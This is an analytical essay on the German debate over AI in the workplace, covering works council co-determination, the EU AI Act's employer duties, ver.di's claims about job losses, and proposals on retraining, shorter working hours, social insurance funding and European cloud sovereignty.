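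The DGB replies that co-determination saves effort when it begins early, since it reduces conflict and makes the introduction smoother. The traffic-light system supports this argument, because once the parties have agreed that a translation tool is green, the employer can install it quickly and keep the long discussion for software that ranks employees. The reply is plausible for large firms that introduce dozens of systems, but a company with 40 employees and one chatbot would have to spend time negotiating a framework and would gain much less from it.

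The DGB also cites ifo Institute research on robots in production, which found that three years after automation, incomes were 10% higher and productivity 30% higher in firms with works councils than in firms without them. But factory robots are a distant comparison for AI in an insurance office, and firms with works councils tend to be larger, which may explain some of the difference. The firms were also operating under existing law, so the figures support having a works council more than giving it new rights.

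Both sides want legal certainty. In *KI im Betrieb* (2024), the BDA asks for practical guidance on the vague terms in the EU AI Act and for one central authority instead of a "jungle" of them. The employers have since moved further from the unions on councils' rights. In September 2026 they proposed limiting and speeding up councils' participation in certain cases, so that companies could act more freely in crises and restructuring, as dpa-AFX's *Arbeitgeber* (2026) reports. IG Metall objected to any such cut, according to dpa-AFX's *IG Metall* (2026).

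The disagreement continued in December 2026, when the DGB and the BDA agreed on a joint position on the opportunities of AI for the economy but not on the role of co-determination, according to the news report *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026). A month earlier, ver.di and Fraunhofer IAO had included employee participation in their joint theses. Participation in general is easy to endorse, and it commits an employer to much less than a right that a conciliation board can enforce.

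### What the EU AI Act adds

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected employees before using a high-risk AI system at the workplace, such as software that ranks job applicants. The European Parliament had also wanted a duty to consult, as Müller noted during the negotiations in 2023, but the final text does not contain one. In Germany, section 90 of the Works Constitution Act already requires employers to consult the works council when they plan to use AI.

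The regulation may help councils indirectly, because providers of high-risk systems must give employers instructions that describe a system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and arrangements for human oversight. A works council can ask its employer for documents it needs for its work, so it could obtain information that vendors have often kept to themselves. Since February 2025, the regulation has also banned most emotion recognition at work, whose use in call centres ver.di's Mühlberg opposed in 2018.

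The duties for high-risk AI systems were due in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in areas such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. This also delays the employer's duty to inform workers' representatives.

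Germany could act before the European duties apply, because the regulation expressly allows member states to keep or introduce rules that are more favourable to workers, and allows collective agreements to do the same. The DGB wanted the government to use this clause to strengthen co-determination in the national law that implements the regulation. Until the European duties apply, a works council whose employer buys recruitment software has to rely on the Works Constitution Act and whatever it can negotiate.

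## What does ver.di say about jobs, and who should gain?

ver.di's chair, Frank Werneke, says that AI is already costing jobs in banks, insurance companies, telecommunications, call centres and IT firms. In the interview that the Funke newspapers published in early November 2026, he described a continuous reduction in employment there as a result of AI, according to Unternehmen-Heute. He wants to prevent dismissals caused by AI, but he did not predict mass unemployment. Many older workers are retiring and employers are refilling their posts, so Werneke thinks it is an open question whether the gains and losses will balance. For now, he said, one can only speculate about the future labour market.

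He also sees an opportunity in AI taking over some routine tasks, which are often not the most exciting part of a job. The remaining work could then become more demanding and be graded higher. Higher pay would not follow automatically, because German collective agreements usually assign jobs to pay groups according to their tasks, and someone would have to review the grading after the software is introduced. If the software took over the difficult tasks instead, that review could put the employee in a lower pay group.

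The union expected effects on employment long before this, and in its first AI paper, in 2018, it asked for shorter working hours to cope with them. Werneke's earlier statements were mostly about rights. In December 2024 he signed election demands that called for more co-determination over AI. *Verdi droht mit Protesten gegen Kündigungsschutz-Lockerung* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he threatened the federal government with protests if it loosened protection against dismissal. By November he was saying that the union was already seeing job losses. He added that AI was changing work perhaps faster than anyone had imagined two or three years earlier, and that it affected practically every job.

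### How many jobs is AI costing?

In the reported passages, Werneke gave no figures for the job losses. ver.di has members on works councils across these industries, so it is well placed to notice when departments shrink, but it has more difficulty telling why. Banks were closing branches and telecommunications companies were cutting staff long before generative AI, and call centre work can move abroad.

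AI use by industry fits his account. The two industries with the highest AI use in the DGB's 2022 survey, information and communication and finance and insurance, are both on his list. Utilities and waste disposal followed with 30%, transport with 19% and public administration with 15%, according to Müller's slides in HPR. In the 2024 survey, larger service companies often used AI for administrative tasks, apart from IT purposes such as security, and less often in human resources. But the industries that use the most AI also have the work that is easiest to standardise or relocate, so a match between AI use and job losses does not show that AI caused the losses.

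Announced job cuts are easier to count. Müller's slides quote a September 2025 report by the public broadcaster WDR that Lufthansa planned to cut 4,000 jobs by 2030, mainly in administration, IT, accounting, human resources and customer service. AI was supposed to help streamline the organisation. Lufthansa may end up cutting more or fewer jobs, and it is unclear how many of the 4,000 would have gone without AI. A company that wants to save money has some reason to mention AI, since investors tend to prefer modernisation to cutbacks.

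The same WDR report cites a survey by the ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich. More than 40% of German companies were using AI, and 27% expected to cut jobs with it, by about 8% on average. If 8% is the average among the companies that expect cuts, and those companies are of average size, the cuts would come to about 2% of all jobs (0.27 × 8%). The cuts are managers' expectations, and the calculation leaves out companies that expect to hire.

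The Federal Employment Agency has made a forecast of similar size. Its head, Andrea Nahles, expects AI to eliminate 800,000 jobs within 15 years and create a similar number, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Nahles* (2026). The losses would average about 53,000 a year, far fewer than the number of people who retire in Germany each year. The average could be misleading if most losses came early or in a few cities with many insurers and banks. Nahles had already urged people in July 2026 to embrace the opportunity rather than the apocalypse, according to Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Nahles wirbt für KI*.

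The government took the same line at its Digital Summit in early November. Knauth (2026), in *Regierung und BA sehen Job-Chancen durch KI*, reports that labour minister Alexander Schweitzer considered the opportunities much larger than the worries. Enzo Weber of the Federal Employment Agency's Institute for Employment Research (IAB) said that AI would not reduce the total need for labour. In his view, it brings investment and new business models, which raise productivity and incomes and so create jobs. As evidence, he pointed to the number of highly qualified employees, which has continued to grow strongly since 2022.

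That growth was measured, but it is weak evidence of AI's part in it, because the share of highly qualified people in the workforce was rising anyway as better-educated cohorts replaced older ones. It is a fair argument against the idea that AI is already making skilled work unnecessary, but it doesn't help much in judging what is happening to claims clerks or call centre agents, many of whom trained on the job or through an apprenticeship.

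Weber and Werneke could easily both be right, because Weber is talking about the whole economy, while Werneke is talking mainly about five industries and leaves the overall balance open. They still disagree about how easily people in those industries can move to new jobs elsewhere. A 52-year-old clerk in Cologne gains nothing from a new data engineering job in Munich unless somebody pays for several years of retraining, and probably wouldn't benefit even then.

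None of these figures measures how many jobs AI has eliminated. To measure that, researchers would have to compare similar departments with and without AI over several years, counting posts left unfilled as well as dismissals, and allowing for falling demand and work that moved elsewhere. Werneke's claim is a plausible report from people close to the events, and Nahles's figure is a forecast that nobody can check for years.

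### Preventing dismissals

German law does not forbid dismissing people because of AI. In firms with more than ten employees, the employer may dismiss for operational reasons if a job disappears and the firm has no other suitable vacancy. When choosing among comparable employees, the employer must consider age, length of service, dependants and severe disability. Courts rarely question whether the reorganisation made business sense.

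Under a job-security clause, the employer promises not to dismiss anyone for operational reasons for an agreed period, say until the end of 2029, and has to offer retraining or a transfer if a post disappears. For those who leave anyway, the "socially acceptable way out" in ver.di's template for process agreements usually means early retirement or voluntary severance pay. Job-security clauses are the most developed of the union's remedies, because unions have negotiated them for decades in other kinds of restructuring.

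A clause that forbids only dismissals "because of AI" would be hard to enforce, since the employer could blame falling demand or a merger. A ban on all operational dismissals avoids that argument, but the employer will want more in return. A works council cannot force the employer to agree to such a clause, but ver.di can demand it in a collective agreement and call a strike if no existing agreement rules one out.

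Such a clause protects the employees more than the jobs. A bank that loses 5% of its staff to retirement each year can shrink by almost a quarter in five years without dismissing anyone. Employees on fixed-term contracts leave when their contracts expire, and an outside call centre loses the work when the client cancels. Werneke's aim of preventing dismissals is therefore compatible with the steady loss of employment he describes. This loss mostly affects young applicants, who are not hired in the first place.

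### Time to learn something else

The 2018 paper asks for state support for part-time study (*Bildungsteilzeit*) and for federal rules on further training. An employee would cut their hours for a while to take a course, keep the job, and receive public money for part of the lost pay. For example, a clerk could spend two years working three days a week and training as an IT specialist on the other two days.

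Germany already has a similar scheme for employees who retrain because structural change threatens their jobs. Since April 2024, the Federal Employment Agency has paid them a qualification allowance that replaces 60% of their lost net pay, or 67% if they have children. The employer pays for the course. A substantial part of the workforce must need training, and most firms need a works agreement or collective agreement that provides for it. The allowance does little for people whose employers have no plan for such training, but part-time study could help them.

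ver.di's demand is concrete in its mechanism but not in its terms. In Müller's summary there is no rate of pay, no maximum length and no rule on whether an employer may refuse. These details would decide who uses it. With a low rate, the scheme would mainly suit people with savings or a well-paid partner, and few call centre agents would be among them.

The government's plans are more modest. Schweitzer announced an online course for early 2027 that will teach the basics of AI to employees and anyone else interested. It may well help a clerk use the new software, but it will not qualify anyone for a different occupation.

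### Shorter hours, with numbers

When software makes work faster, the gain can go to customers as lower prices, to owners as profit, or to employees as pay or free time. ver.di's demand for shorter hours would give employees part of the gain as free time and spread the remaining work over more people.

In a hypothetical team, 20 insurance clerks each work 38 hours a week, or 760 hours in total. If new software raises their output per hour by 25%, the same work takes 760 ÷ 1.25 = 608 hours a week. The insurer can then keep 16 clerks on 38 hours and cut four posts, or keep all 20 on 30.4 hours.

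If the 20 clerks keep their full weekly pay, their hourly pay also rises by 25%. The insurer then pays the same wages for the same work and has to find the money for the software elsewhere. Few employers would agree to that. The two sides might settle on a 10% cut in hours, to 34.2 a week, at full weekly pay. If the number of claims grows, the team can handle 12.5% more than before for the same wage bill. If it doesn't, the insurer needs only about 18 clerks, so the compromise saves roughly two of the four posts.

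The 30.4-hour version comes close to the 30-hour week that some delegates wanted at the 2019 congress. But a 25% gain is large for a whole job. If the software halves the time for a task that takes a fifth of the week, total working time falls by only 10%.

The calculation also depends on the kind of work. A hospital ward needs nurses all night however quickly they write their notes, so shorter hours there require more staff and more money. ver.di represents both nurses and insurance clerks, and if it negotiates shorter hours only where AI produces large gains, only the clerks will get a shorter week.

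ver.di could pursue shorter working hours through collective bargaining, without a new law, but it has not made them a specific demand tied to AI. The 2018 paper mentions "concepts" for reducing working time but gives no number of hours and no rule for sharing productivity gains.

### Social insurance and the profits from AI

ver.di's most far-reaching remedy, and its least worked-out, is to put part of the gains from AI into social insurance, which covers pensions, health, long-term care and unemployment. Employers and employees pay for most of it through contributions on wages, which total a little over 40% of gross pay up to a ceiling. If an insurance company replaces a clerk who earned €4,000 a month with AI, social insurance loses roughly €1,700 a month, even if the company's profits rise. The loss disappears if the clerk soon finds an equally well-paid job, so the case for this remedy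 depends heavily on whether Weber or the pessimists prove right.

The government could collect the money by raising taxes on profits and passing the revenue to the pension fund, which already receives large federal subsidies. It could also charge contributions on a company's value added, roughly its wages and profits together. If automation shifts €10 million from wages to profits, value added and the contribution stay the same. Hospitals and care homes, where wages make up most of the costs, might pay less than today if this charge replaced part of the current contribution on wages.

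A charge on AI profits alone would be much harder to administer. An insurer's accounts do not show how much of its profit comes from a chatbot, and the insurer would have an incentive to understate the amount. Part of the gain may also go to the American company that supplies the model, and a German levy on the insurer's profits would not capture that part. A tax on value added or on all profits avoids having to measure the gains from AI, but it also falls on companies that have gained nothing from it. The 2018 paper does not choose between these options, so for now the demand sets out who should benefit but not how the tax would work.

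### European AI and European servers

In the same interview, Werneke called for more independence from AI manufacturers in the United States and China. He wants European cloud services (computing power and storage that companies rent) that neither the US nor the Chinese government can access. He also considers it important for Europe to develop its own AI, which he linked to the continent's resilience.

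Employees have an interest in where their data goes. A bank that runs an AI assistant on rented servers may store records of who asked it what, and when. Under the US Cloud Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data from providers under US jurisdiction even when the servers are in Europe. Employees also have a financial interest in using European providers, because the profits would be easier to tax and the skilled workers easier to organise. Werneke did not make this second argument in the reported remarks, but it fits the demand that social insurance should share in the gains.

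European AI would do little for clerks whose jobs are at risk, because European software can replace them as well as American software can. A European vendor also doesn't necessarily give a works council more insight into its product. A company can use some foreign models without a foreign cloud by downloading them and running them on its own servers. This keeps its data in-house, but the company still depends on others for the next version.

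Karsten Wildberger, the federal digital minister, also wants more digital sovereignty but warned against cutting Europe off from international partners, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Wildberger*. He was contributing to the same debate as Werneke, not replying to him directly. He had taken a similar position in October 2025, when he wanted German companies to be able to choose where their data is stored and who operates the infrastructure (Rinke and Murray, 2025, *EU need for 'digital sovereignty' does not mean protectionism, German minister says*).

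On 1 November 2026 Wildberger went further, telling the public broadcaster ARD that some US providers were building sovereign services from which no data would flow out. Beckedahl (2026), in *Souveränitäswashing erreicht die Bundesregierung*, objects that the Cloud Act also covers subsidiaries, and that a representative of Microsoft France could not guarantee under oath that no data would go to US authorities. If that is right, a US provider's German subsidiary does not meet Werneke's condition, even if its data centre is in Germany. Encryption helps when a company only stores files and keeps the key itself, but an AI model usually has to process text in readable form.

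The choice between the two positions depends partly on how quickly companies can switch to European providers. In the survey behind Bitkom's *Europas Weg in die digitale Souveränität* (2025), 89% of companies that import digital goods or services felt dependent on them, and 57% of companies could survive for at most a year without digital imports. A rapid break would therefore endanger jobs that Werneke wants to protect. Wildberger's approach avoids this risk but gives companies less reason to switch.

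The European Commission is not pushing hard for what Werneke wants either. It now favours the industrial use of AI over developing top models of its own, and its cloud plans leave room for US companies, according to Ströbele Romero (*Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität*, 2026). Wildberger, however, said at the end of November that Germany and Europe could still catch up with the US and China in AI (*Wildberger hält europäische KI-Aufholjagd für möglich*, 2026).
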